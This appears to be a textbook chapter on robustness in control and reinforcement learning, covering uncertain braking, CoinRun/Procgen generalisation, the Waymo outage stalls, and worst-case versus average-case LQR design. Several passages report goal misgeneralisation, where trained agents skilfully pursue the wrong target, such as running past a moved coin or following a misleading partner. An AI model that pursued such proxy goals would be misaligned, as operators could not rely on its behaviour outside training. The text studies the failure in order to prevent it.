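On ice the brakes deliver only $0.2g$, but the controller still computes $h$ as if they delivered $0.7g$. If the car brakes fully from 35 m, $h$ starts to fall at about 14 metres per second instead of holding steady. It reaches zero after 0.4 seconds, and the car later hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s. Better braking could not have prevented the collision, because the true stopping distance already exceeded the gap by 67 m when braking began. The controller had calculated that the car was in the safe set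 when it was already outside the true one.

A designer can repair the proof by using the lowest friction in the uncertainty set. The car must then keep a 102 m gap on every road, or slow to under 12 m/s if it keeps the 35 m gap. The repaired proof still assumes, for instance, that the road is level, and a 5% downhill slope would increase the icy stopping distance to about 136 m. It also assumes that $d$ is known, although in practice a neural network may have to estimate it from camera images. Troubitsyna and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to link a requirement about objects to a network that receives pixels. A runtime safety filter that uses $h$ to override commands depends on all these assumptions.

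A boundary learned from data can have the same problem. A program could fit the line between safe and dangerous combinations of gap and speed from recorded emergency stops, but if every stop took place on dry roads, it would learn the dry-road curve however many recordings it had. Adding stops on ice helps only if the program has an input that distinguishes ice, such as temperature or wheel slip. Without one, a least-squares fit to equal numbers of dry and icy stops would give a distance of about 66 m at 20 m/s, which is longer than necessary on the dry road and far too short on ice. The drone specialists that crashed on the larger craft had likewise learned to fly with only one set of dynamics.

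### How many levels an agent needs

A policy trained in only a few conditions can succeed by responding to anything that happens to accompany success. If every practice road has a billboard just before a sharp bend, braking at the billboard works as well as braking for the bend. Training on more roads breaks the coincidence, and two sets of experiments at OpenAI measured how many training conditions this takes in video games.

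The first used CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for the purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left, must avoid obstacles that kill it on contact, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin at the far right. A program generates as many levels as the experimenter wants. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows some of the success rates, in per cent, for a small three-layer network and a deeper one.

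| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents that had almost mastered 100 training levels of a game failed a third of the new ones. A deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between its success rates on training and new levels under two percentage points, and a small network needed 16,000. In a second game, made up of random mazes, a gap of more than five points remained at 32,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000. The number of training levels needed evidently depends on the task and the network, so these figures can't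 be applied to an autonomous car.

With the training set fixed at 500 levels, adding randomness improved the agent's results on new levels. Replacing some of its actions with random ones, or rewarding it for varying its actions, helped more than standard methods against overfitting did. Covering parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles, which closely resembles visual domain randomisation, also helped.

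*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, which extended the experiment to 16 games and up to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Larger networks again generalised better. Other agents played one fixed sequence of levels, as they would in many older video games. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters shuffled the order, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

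Later work has not overturned these findings. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes significant differences between training and test scores in all the Procgen games for agents trained with PPO, the algorithm behind most of the original results. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, adds that experimenters should compare these scores with random play. In the game heist, agents trained on 200 levels scored 2.88 on new levels, while random play scored 3.15. Longer training raised the agents' scores on the training levels to roughly twice the random score but did not improve their scores on new levels.

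Keshari also found that the way a policy selects its actions can determine whether it does better or worse than random play. The networks output a probability for each action. In the game miner, agents that sampled from those probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, five times as much as random play. The same networks scored 0.60, about half as much as random play, when they always took the most probable action. An engineer who tests one version and installs the other has therefore not tested the installed controller. Keshari worked alone with a small training budget, and fully trained policies may not show such extreme differences.

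All these test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so none of the experiments tests extrapolation.

### The moved coin

CoinRun's generator varied the layout, obstacles and scenery of each level, but always put the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

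Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong target, even though the reward was correct throughout training. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction matters for safety because a skilful agent with the wrong target can do more damage than one that stops working.

A success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at dodging monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a cleaner check by making the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as before.

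Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned instead. PPO trains two components, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how much reward will follow. The estimates were high near the wall at the end of a level, with or without a coin there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, even though its reward estimates were highest there. The component that estimates reward had apparently learned the accidental cue "reach the wall", while the one that chooses actions had learned a different one, "move right".

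Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of it. However, a little randomisation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept using the location as a cue until they scattered the cheese over quite a large region.

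Training may not correct an accidental goal if only a few levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose that these levels make up a fraction $p$ of the training set, and that scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the accidental goal does as well as possible on all other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is within $p$ of the best achievable. If training stops once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $p \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this and also reports the failure in simulated mazes with ordinary domain randomisation. The theorem establishes only that the failure is possible. In CoinRun, a policy that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of the average score, and that was evidently enough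 for training to correct it.

Randomised training can still produce a controller that relies on the wrong cue if it never varies the relevant feature, however many environments it uses. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, but the coin's position never varied in training, and the agent ignored the coin. Similarly, millions of simulated streets with random weather and traffic will not teach a car to distinguish "stop at a red light" from "stop where other cars stop" unless some streets have red lights without stopped cars, or stopped cars without red lights.

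Sometimes training doesn't establish which cue a controller should follow, and only the designer can decide which is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so colour was no worse a guide to the goal than shape. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

### Familiar hazards and changed tasks

Cautious behaviour learned in one setting can fail to generalise, just as a skill can. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but each destroys the next monster that attacks. They trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it for 200 steps. Later in the test, trained agents had often destroyed every monster, but this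 one kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced some time without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of 200 steps.

The agent created the unfamiliar setting itself by destroying the monsters. No list of weather conditions or plant parameters would have included it. Similarly, an operator may expand a fleet because its first vehicles performed well, and the larger fleet then changes the traffic around each car.

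A task's structure can also change while every physical parameter stays the same. In a maze game by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

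A controller may also fail when a guide it learned to follow in training becomes unreliable. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, even though its inputs included the reward it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and incurred far fewer penalties.

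### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, with some stopping in the middle of intersections.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat an intersection with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. During one large outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

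The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing on the incident in March 2026, reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants and that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area. Staffing that depends on cars needing help at different times fails when one event affects them all. In a made-up example where each check takes one minute, if each of 800 cars asks for a check every two hours, about seven assistants are busy at any moment. If each car asks every five minutes, the fleet needs 160 assistants.

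Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, states that workers had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. In January, a Waymo representative had described the obstruction of emergency vehicles as a "small number of instances", Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

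When a single car reaches a dark traffic signal, stopping to ask for help is sensible and causes a short delay. Waymo's caution may well help in ordinary traffic, where the company claims its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the city. The harm came when hundreds of cars followed the same rule at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that untangling them is hard if the system treats each car as independent. In the notation used earlier, $\theta$ already included a dark signal for each car, but apparently not the number of other cars waiting for help.

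The cause of the stoppages is not certain. Waymo attributes them to the backlog, but *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have left cars unable to contact anyone. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This addresses power cuts but probably little else. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of its cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of charge and needed towing.

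### The case for specialists

Not every controller needs to work everywhere. The braking rule with a 35 m gap is adequate for a vehicle that never leaves a dry test track. Driverless metro trains run on tracks closed to other traffic, and many industrial robots work behind fences that keep people out. A narrow operating domain is much easier to verify. If three conditions matter and each can take five values, there are 125 combinations to test. With eight conditions, there are 390,625.

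A narrow domain also suits the formal verification tools that engineers have. Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt that anyone will model whole neural networks formally, but they report successful verification of decision-making and path-planning components. Such proofs usually cover only the core safety-related functions, and a small domain has fewer outside conditions that a proof might leave out.

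Broader training does not always produce a better controller. The general racing policy was slower on the small drone than the best specialist policies. He and Xu cite studies of robot learning in which policies trained only on data from the target task matched policies that used visual features learned from much larger collections. They also warn that a policy trained on mixed datasets may learn to recognise which dataset an example came from, which is another accidental cue. Their survey leaves out autonomous driving, so this evidence comes mainly from robot arms and walking machines.

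The defence depends on something keeping the controller inside its domain. For a metro, the fence and rails mostly do this. On a public road, changing conditions can take a moving car outside its domain, so the car must detect the change in time and have a safe response. To stop from 20 m/s for an obstacle on ice, it must detect the low friction while it is still more than 102 m away. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the industry has no common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its operating domain.

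Operators can also enforce a boundary by withdrawing the fleet. Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm on 18 November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). By then, several cars had failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

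## Choosing what to optimise: one model, the worst case or the average

Fences, rails and paused fleets narrow the conditions a controller meets, but they never reduce them to a single plant. Even on a dry test track, a vehicle runs with different loads and tyres of different ages. The designer therefore has to decide how much good performance on one plant should count against poor performance on another. The objective being optimised includes that decision, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

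### Three objectives and a compromise

As before, $J(\pi,\theta)$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ on plant $\theta$, and $\Theta$ is the uncertainty set. Let $\hat\theta$ be the nominal model and $P$ a probability distribution over plants. The three standard objectives are

$$\text{nominal:} \quad \max_\pi \; J(\pi,\hat\theta)$$

$$\text{worst case:} \quad \max_\pi \; \min_{\theta\in\Theta} J(\pi,\theta)$$

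$$\text{average case:} \quad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

Nominal design, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, treats the best estimate as exact. Doyle's fragile controller and the racing policy trained without randomisation both came from nominal design. Worst-case design needs a set of plants but no probabilities, and a single difficult plant in the set can determine the controller. Average-case design does need probabilities, and domain randomisation implements it by sampling plants from $P$.

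Conditional value at risk lies between the worst case and the average. It is the mean performance on the worst few per cent of plants. If $y_\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the level that the policy falls below on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of plants, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\;\middle|\;J(\pi,\theta)\le y_\varepsilon(\pi)\right].$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ this objective is the average, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. A designer who chooses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ considers only the tenth of plants on which the policy does worst.

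### A plant with one unknown number

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use a plant simple enough to work through by hand:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -g\,x_t.$$

The state $x$ is a deviation from the target, $w$ is random noise with variance 1, and the designer chooses the gain $g$. Each step costs $x^2 + 1000u^2$, so effort is expensive. With feedback, $x_{t+1} = (a-g)x_t + w_t$. If $|a-g|<1$, the variance of $x$ settles at $1/(1-(a-g)^2)$, and the average cost per step is

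$$C(g,a) = \frac{1+1000g^2}{1-(a-g)^2}.$$

Otherwise the deviation grows without limit and the cost is infinite. Control theorists usually minimise a cost like this one instead of maximising performance, so every max above becomes a min and vice versa.

Suppose the designer knows only that $a$ is 1.01, 1.05 or 1.09, each equally likely. With no control, deviations would grow by 1%, 5% or 9% per step. The table gives the best gain under each objective. With three plants, the natural version of conditional value at risk is the mean cost on the worst two.

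| Design | Gain $g$ | Cost, $a=1.01$ | Cost, $a=1.05$ | Cost, $a=1.09$ | Unstable from $a=$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, for 1.01 | 0.042 | 44 | infinite | infinite | 1.042 |
| Nominal, for 1.05 | 0.106 | 67 | 112 | 384 | 1.106 |
| Average case | 0.145 | 87 | 122 | 206 | 1.145 |
| Mean of worst two | 0.157 | 94 | 127 | 198 | 1.157 |
| Worst case | 0.177 | 106 | 136 | 194 | 1.177 |

A designer who assumes $a=1.01$ gets a controller that performs excellently on that plant but fails to stabilise the other two. Because the objective penalises control effort heavily, the optimal gain is only just large enough to stabilise the plant, and an error of about 3% in $a$ is enough to cause failure. The nominal design for the middle plant happens to stabilise all three, but barely.

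The average-case design's cost is 8% above the optimum on the middle plant, but it nearly halves the cost on the hardest one, which looks worthwhile. The worst-case design lowers the cost on the hardest plant by another 12 and raises it on the easiest by about 18. The worst-case gain is the optimal gain for $a=1.09$, because that plant has the highest cost whatever gain the designer chooses.

None of the five gains stabilises a plant with $a=1.20$. Average-case and worst-case design both improve robustness inside the declared range, though they sacrifice different amounts of performance to do so, and any robustness outside it is incidental. Adding 1.20 to the set and designing for the worst case gives a gain of 0.369, which stabilises all four plants but raises the cost at $a=1.05$ to 255, more than twice the optimum.

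### Rare plants and finite penalties

The average-case result depends on the probabilities, which are often guesses. If the plant with $a=1.09$ has a probability of only 1%, and the other two share the rest equally, a gain of 0.104 gives the best average. The cost on the rare plant is about 420, worse than under the nominal design for $a=1.05$. Minimising the mean of the worst 10%, known as the conditional value at risk, instead gives a gain of 0.128 and a cost of about 233 on that plant. The worst-case design still has a cost of 194 there, since it does not use the probabilities. Conditional value at risk is only a partial defence against rare hazards, because a plant that makes up 1% of the draws makes up at most a tenth of the worst 10%.

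Even in this example, the average-case design keeps the rare plant stable, because one infinite cost would make the whole average infinite. Fujinami and colleagues therefore interpret average-case design as requiring the controller to stabilise nearly all of the distribution. This protection disappears when failure has a finite cost, as it usually does in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the three plants are again equally likely, but the designer caps the cost on each at 230. A gain of about 0.092 then gives the lowest average capped cost, but sacrifices performance on the hardest plant. The uncapped cost there exceeds 3,000, yet the capped average is 135, compared with 138 for the design that accounts for all three plants. The racing drones' fixed collision penalty also limited how much a crash could reduce the reward, which may be why the general policy could score higher than the 30% specialist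 while crashing more often.

A larger crash penalty helps, but the designer has to guess how large it must be. The designer can instead impose the safety threshold as a constraint and optimise the average among the controllers that satisfy it. If the requirement is a cost of at most 200 on every plant, the average-case gain of 0.145 fails. A gain of about 0.153 meets the requirement and raises the average cost by only 0.4%. No gain could meet a limit of 190, because the worst-case design is the best possible on the hardest plant and costs 194 there. A designer can therefore use worst-case optimisation to check whether a robustness requirement is achievable, even if the final controller comes from another objective.

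### EPOpt: training on the worst runs

Neural-network policies have no cost formula to minimise by hand. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied conditional value at risk to them with a small change to randomised training. In each round, the program draws 240 simulated plants and runs the current policy once on each, for up to 1,000 steps. It then updates the policy using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs with the lowest total reward. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 24 runs.

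The ranking applies to single runs, so an unlucky starting position can put a run on an easy plant among the worst. Training only on the worst runs from the start made learning unstable. Such updates mostly discourage what went wrong, so the policy may never discover a good way to move. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the runs for 100 rounds before switching to the worst fraction for another 100. They also had to subtract a prediction of the expected reward from each run's result, a common step in reinforcement learning, because without it performance collapsed soon after the switch.

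Their main test was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Training varied its torso mass between 3 and 9, with a mean of 6, along with ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives total rewards over a grid of test plants. A reward above 2,500 roughly means the robot hopped forward for the whole run without falling.

| Training objective | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
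|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single nominal model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| Average ($\varepsilon=1$) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| Worst half ($\varepsilon=0.5$) | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| Worst fifth ($\varepsilon=0.2$) | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| Worst tenth ($\varepsilon=0.1$) | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| Worst twentieth ($\varepsilon=0.05$) | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

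Average-case training almost doubled the mean reward of the nominal design. But its 25th-percentile reward was below 2,500, so by that rough measure the robot fell in more than a quarter of the tests. Training on the worst tenth reduced the share of falls to between 5% and 10% and lowered the mean reward by only 5%.

The effect of $\varepsilon$ is uneven, however. Training on the worst half did no better at the bottom of the range than training on everything. Going from a tenth to a twentieth lowered the mean further but barely changed the 5th percentile. A failure rate above 5% would also be far too high for a safety-critical controller, so these results are evidence that the objective improves robustness, but not that it ensures it.

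Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested whether the policy tolerated an error in a parameter that training had not varied. They trained it with the torso mass fixed at 6 and the other three parameters randomised, then tested it on robots with other torso masses. It worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when training had also varied the mass. Policies trained without any randomisation fell over at masses only slightly different from the one used in training. Randomising some parameters therefore gave partial protection against an error in another, at least in this simulator.

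### How much data each objective needs

The objectives so far depend on a known range or distribution of plants. Engineers often have to estimate it from experiments, and the amount of data then affects which objective works best. Fujinami and colleagues' main result concerns this choice of objective.

They consider linear plants of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where the designer measures the whole state but knows none of the entries of the matrices $A$ and $B$. The designer sends random commands to the plant in $N$ separate experiments, records the results and fits the entries by least squares. The Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how precisely the data determine each entry, then gives an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true plant with a chosen probability. Nominal design uses only the centre of this ellipsoid. Worst-case design guards against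 every plant in the ellipsoid, and average-case design draws plants uniformly from it. The ellipsoid shrinks as data accumulate, so the three controllers eventually agree.

Their worst-case objective is unusual because it minimises the largest gap between the controller's cost on a plant and the best achievable cost on that plant, rather than the largest cost. This simplifies the analysis but can change the answer considerably. For $a=1.01$, 1.05 and 1.09, the best achievable costs are 44, 112 and 194. A gain of about 0.130 keeps every gap to roughly 35, whereas the ordinary worst-case gain of 0.177 leaves a gap of 62 on the easiest plant. In this example, the gap-based worst-case design is therefore less cautious than the average-case design, which has a gain of 0.145. An engineer who reads that a controller is "worst-case optimal" should check which quantity the designer minimised.

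Fujinami and colleagues compare the methods by excess cost, which is the controller's cost on the true plant minus the lowest cost possible there. Once $N$ is large enough, the main terms in their upper bounds, apart from constant factors, are

$$\text{nominal and average case:} \quad \frac{\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}, \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:} \quad \frac{d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert}{N}.$$

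Here $d$ is the number of unknown entries, and $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses slightly wrong values. The trace adds the contributions from $d$ directions of error, while the worst-case bound multiplies the largest contribution by $d$. The two bounds agree when every direction matters equally, but the worst-case bound is about $d$ times as large when a single direction dominates, because the designer is guarding against an error entirely in that direction.

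As the data grow, average-case design matches the nominal rate up to a constant factor, and no method can improve on that rate. For worst-case design, the best earlier bound shrank as $1/\sqrt N$. The new bound shrinks as $1/N$, so quadrupling the data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that worst-case design converges more slowly than the other two, but they have not proved a lower bound that would settle the question.

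### Why the worst case wins with little data

The bounds apply only after a minimum number of experiments, which the paper calls the burn-in time. Some of its terms are the same for all three methods. The rest depend on the size of $P(\theta^\star)$, a matrix that describes the lowest achievable cost on the true plant and is large for plants that are hard to control. For nominal design, these terms grow as the tenth power of that size. For average-case design, they grow as the eleventh power, multiplied by the sixteenth power of the actuator strength if the strength exceeds 1. For worst-case design, they grow only as the larger of the fourth power and $1/r^2$, where $r$ measures how far the plant can vary before a single nominal design stops stabilising all the variants.

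For the one-number plant with $a=1.05$, the size is 112. Its tenth power is about $3\times10^{20}$ and its fourth power about $1.6\times10^8$, while $1/r^2$ is less than 2. Stabilising such a plant takes nowhere near $10^{20}$ experiments. The requirements are sufficient but not necessary, and evidently very loose, so even the ranking of the three methods needs other evidence to support it.

Suppose that the true value in the example is $a=1.05$ and a few noisy experiments give an estimate of 1.01. The nominal gain of 0.042 is unstable on the real plant. A worst-case designer takes a range around the estimate. If that range includes 1.05 and lies within 0.3 to 1.8, the resulting gain must stabilise the true plant, because a gain that failed to stabilise any plant in the range would have an infinite worst case. Worst-case design therefore takes less data here than nominal design, which fails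 unless the estimate is accurate. The range only has to contain the true value and be narrow enough for one gain to stabilise every plant in it.

Fujinami and colleagues then tested all three methods on a simulated plant with three state variables, three commands and 18 unknown entries. Without control, the variables grow by roughly 1% per step, and effort is again weighted 1,000 times as heavily as error. They repeated the test with 500 random seeds and compared the median results. Average-case and worst-case design both needed fewer experiments than nominal design to stabilise the plant. With more data, average-case design improved faster than worst-case design and eventually as fast as nominal design.

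The worst-case controller in this test was only an approximation. According to the extended version of *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, it was designed for 30 points sampled from the ellipsoid, which is very few in 18 dimensions, and the chosen confidence setting guaranteed only a 50% chance that the ellipsoid contained the true plant. A stricter worst-case design might have behaved more cautiously. The extended version adds a pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity, which the controller had to keep upright by planning ahead. Over 100 seeds, planning for the average of 15 sampled pendulums beat planning for the single best estimate when data were scarce, and the two improved at the same rate later. This test had no worst-case controller, so all three approaches were compared on only one linear plant.

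The theory does not explain why randomisation did well with little data. The proven burn-in time is longer for average-case design than for nominal design, although the experiments suggest the opposite. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that, for a wide distribution, the average-case controller does very badly close to the true plant while doing well elsewhere. This can happen when a plant has little weight in the average, as with the plant of 1% probability, whose cost rose to 420.

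They also assume that the true plant is linear and that some setting of $A$ and $B$ describes it exactly. The simulators that robotics engineers randomise have other errors too, such as omitting the joint springs of the walking robot described earlier. Fujinami and colleagues say that tolerance of such errors is a key reason randomisation succeeds in practice, but they leave its analysis to future work. Their result supports randomised training when the errors are in the parameters, but does not cover errors in the form of the model.

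### Computing the average-case controller

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem is to control a linear plant at the lowest quadratic cost. For a single nominal model, the solution comes from one standard matrix equation. Minimising the average cost over many plants has no known solution of this kind, so a program has to search for the gain. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that gradient descent can find the best gain for a fixed sample of plants.

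The search must start from a gain that stabilises every sampled plant, because otherwise the average cost is infinite and there is no gradient to follow. Finding such a gain can be the hardest part. One method first discounts future costs so heavily that even an uncontrolled plant has a finite total cost. For $a=1.09$, this happens when each step counts for less than 84% of the one before. The method finds a good gain for the discounted problem, then reduces the discount and searches again from that gain, repeating until future costs count in full.

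The proof requires the sampled plants to be extremely similar. For the one-number plant near $a=1.05$, its condition allows values of $a$ to differ by only about $10^{-17}$, whereas the three plants in the table differ by up to 0.08. In practice the method seems to work with much larger differences. In the team's numerical experiments, differences between plants never prevented convergence unless no single gain could stabilise them all. On a real rotary pendulum, with only coarse estimates of several physical parameters, the average-case controller kept the pendulum upright more often than a nominal one.

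The same program can minimise entropic risk, another compromise between the average and the worst case:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[\exp\left(t\,C(g,\theta)\right)\right].$$

A value of $t$ near zero gives the average, and a large one approaches the worst case. Unlike conditional value at risk, this measure uses every plant, but it gives exponentially more weight to those on which the controller performs worse. The search converged in a test with $t=1$, though convergence has not been proved.

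Several papers from 2026 improve the search itself. A controller tuned to a small fixed sample can suit those plants better than the distribution they came from. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) show that drawing new plants at every step, as most robotics engineers do when they use domain randomisation, leads close to the true optimum. They balanced a simulated pole of uncertain length, between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, on a moving cart. Over 1,000 trials with eight plants at a time, redrawing took an average of 40.5 seconds, compared with 33.1 for a fixed sample, but it produced controllers that had lower average costs and varied less from trial to trial. Their proof also needs very similar plants, and they call its conditions "very restrictive".

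In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) replace gradient steps with a method that evaluates the current gain on every sampled plant, then moves part of the way towards a new gain computed from those evaluations. They prove that a small enough step always keeps every sampled plant stable and that, under a smoothness assumption, the average cost falls with each step. The intermediate controllers are therefore usable if the search has to stop early. Their example is a pendulum with mass and length uncertain by 25%. Semidefinite programming is an alternative that can add stability constraints directly, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of state variables. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (2026) combines the set-based and average-case approaches. It starts from a certified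 set of models fitted to data, divides the set into parts and seeks one gain for the whole partition.

Sometimes no fixed gain can stabilise every possible plant. If $a$ may be either 1.1 or −1.1, stability requires $g$ to lie within 1 of both values, which is impossible. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* that the command $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous measurement, stabilises both plants. For ten simulated pendulums with masses and lengths drawn from 0.5 to 5.0, their program began to find good controllers only when the command could depend on the current measurement and the four before it. Memory of this kind is a first step towards adaptive policies, but no linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilise a plant if the designer doesn't know whether a positive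 command pushes it up or down.

### A guide to choosing

The choice of objective should depend first on how severe a failure could be. If one failure could kill someone, the requirement has to hold on every plant in the uncertainty set, and only the worst-case objective expresses that directly. An engineer can still optimise the average or conditional value at risk, but must then impose the requirement separately and check it. If failures are minor and recoverable, as when a warehouse robot drops a parcel, the average is probably the right objective.

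| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Much data on one plant that changes little | Nominal design, then a check of the stability margins | The optimisation itself does nothing to protect the margins |
| Little data, serious failures, a small and nearly linear plant | Worst case over the range that the data allow | Slow or overcautious if the range is too wide |
| A complex simulator and cheap failures | Average case | Rare plants may get very poor control |
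| A complex simulator and serious failures | Conditional value at risk with a small $\varepsilon$, plus a search for failures | Very rare hazards still carry little weight |
| No fixed controller works on all the plants | A controller with memory, or a narrower operating domain | Harder to design and verify |

The amount of data matters most early in a project. With only a handful of experiments, an engineer should design for the whole range of models consistent with the data rather than for the nominal model alone. As measurements accumulate, that range shrinks and caution sacrifices less performance, so it is better to recompute the controller after each batch of data than to keep the first cautious version. This assumes that the new data come from the plant the controller will run. Data from one prototype provide little information about variation across a production line.

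The amount of computation required often decides the choice of objective in practice. Exact worst-case design involves matrix inequalities that are computationally demanding even for linear plants. There is no general way to find the worst plant in a detailed simulator, though engineers can approximate the worst case by training a second program to find difficult conditions. Average-case training runs many simulations in parallel and needs only a random number generator. Conditional value at risk is almost as simple, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it discards nine tenths of the simulated runs. For a plant with only a few state variables, all of these methods take little computation, so an engineer can compute the controller for every objective and compare their performance plant by plant before choosing.

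## Choosing what to randomise and how widely

All of these objectives take the set or distribution of plants as given. An engineer has to specify it, parameter by parameter, before training starts, and there is little theory to help. He and Xu describe the choice of ranges as still largely empirical. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees that the real system lies inside the ranges, and that performance can depend heavily on which parameters the engineer varies.

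### A procedure for setting ranges

The order of work below is close to the one Lee recommends for tasks that need precision.

1. List the uncertain quantities: mass and where it sits, friction, motor strength and lag, delay, sensor error, and outside pushes.
2. Measure whatever can be measured on the real plant, and put those values in the nominal model.
3. Give each quantity a range that covers what is still unknown about it.
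4. Exclude combinations that no real plant could have.
5. Train the policy.
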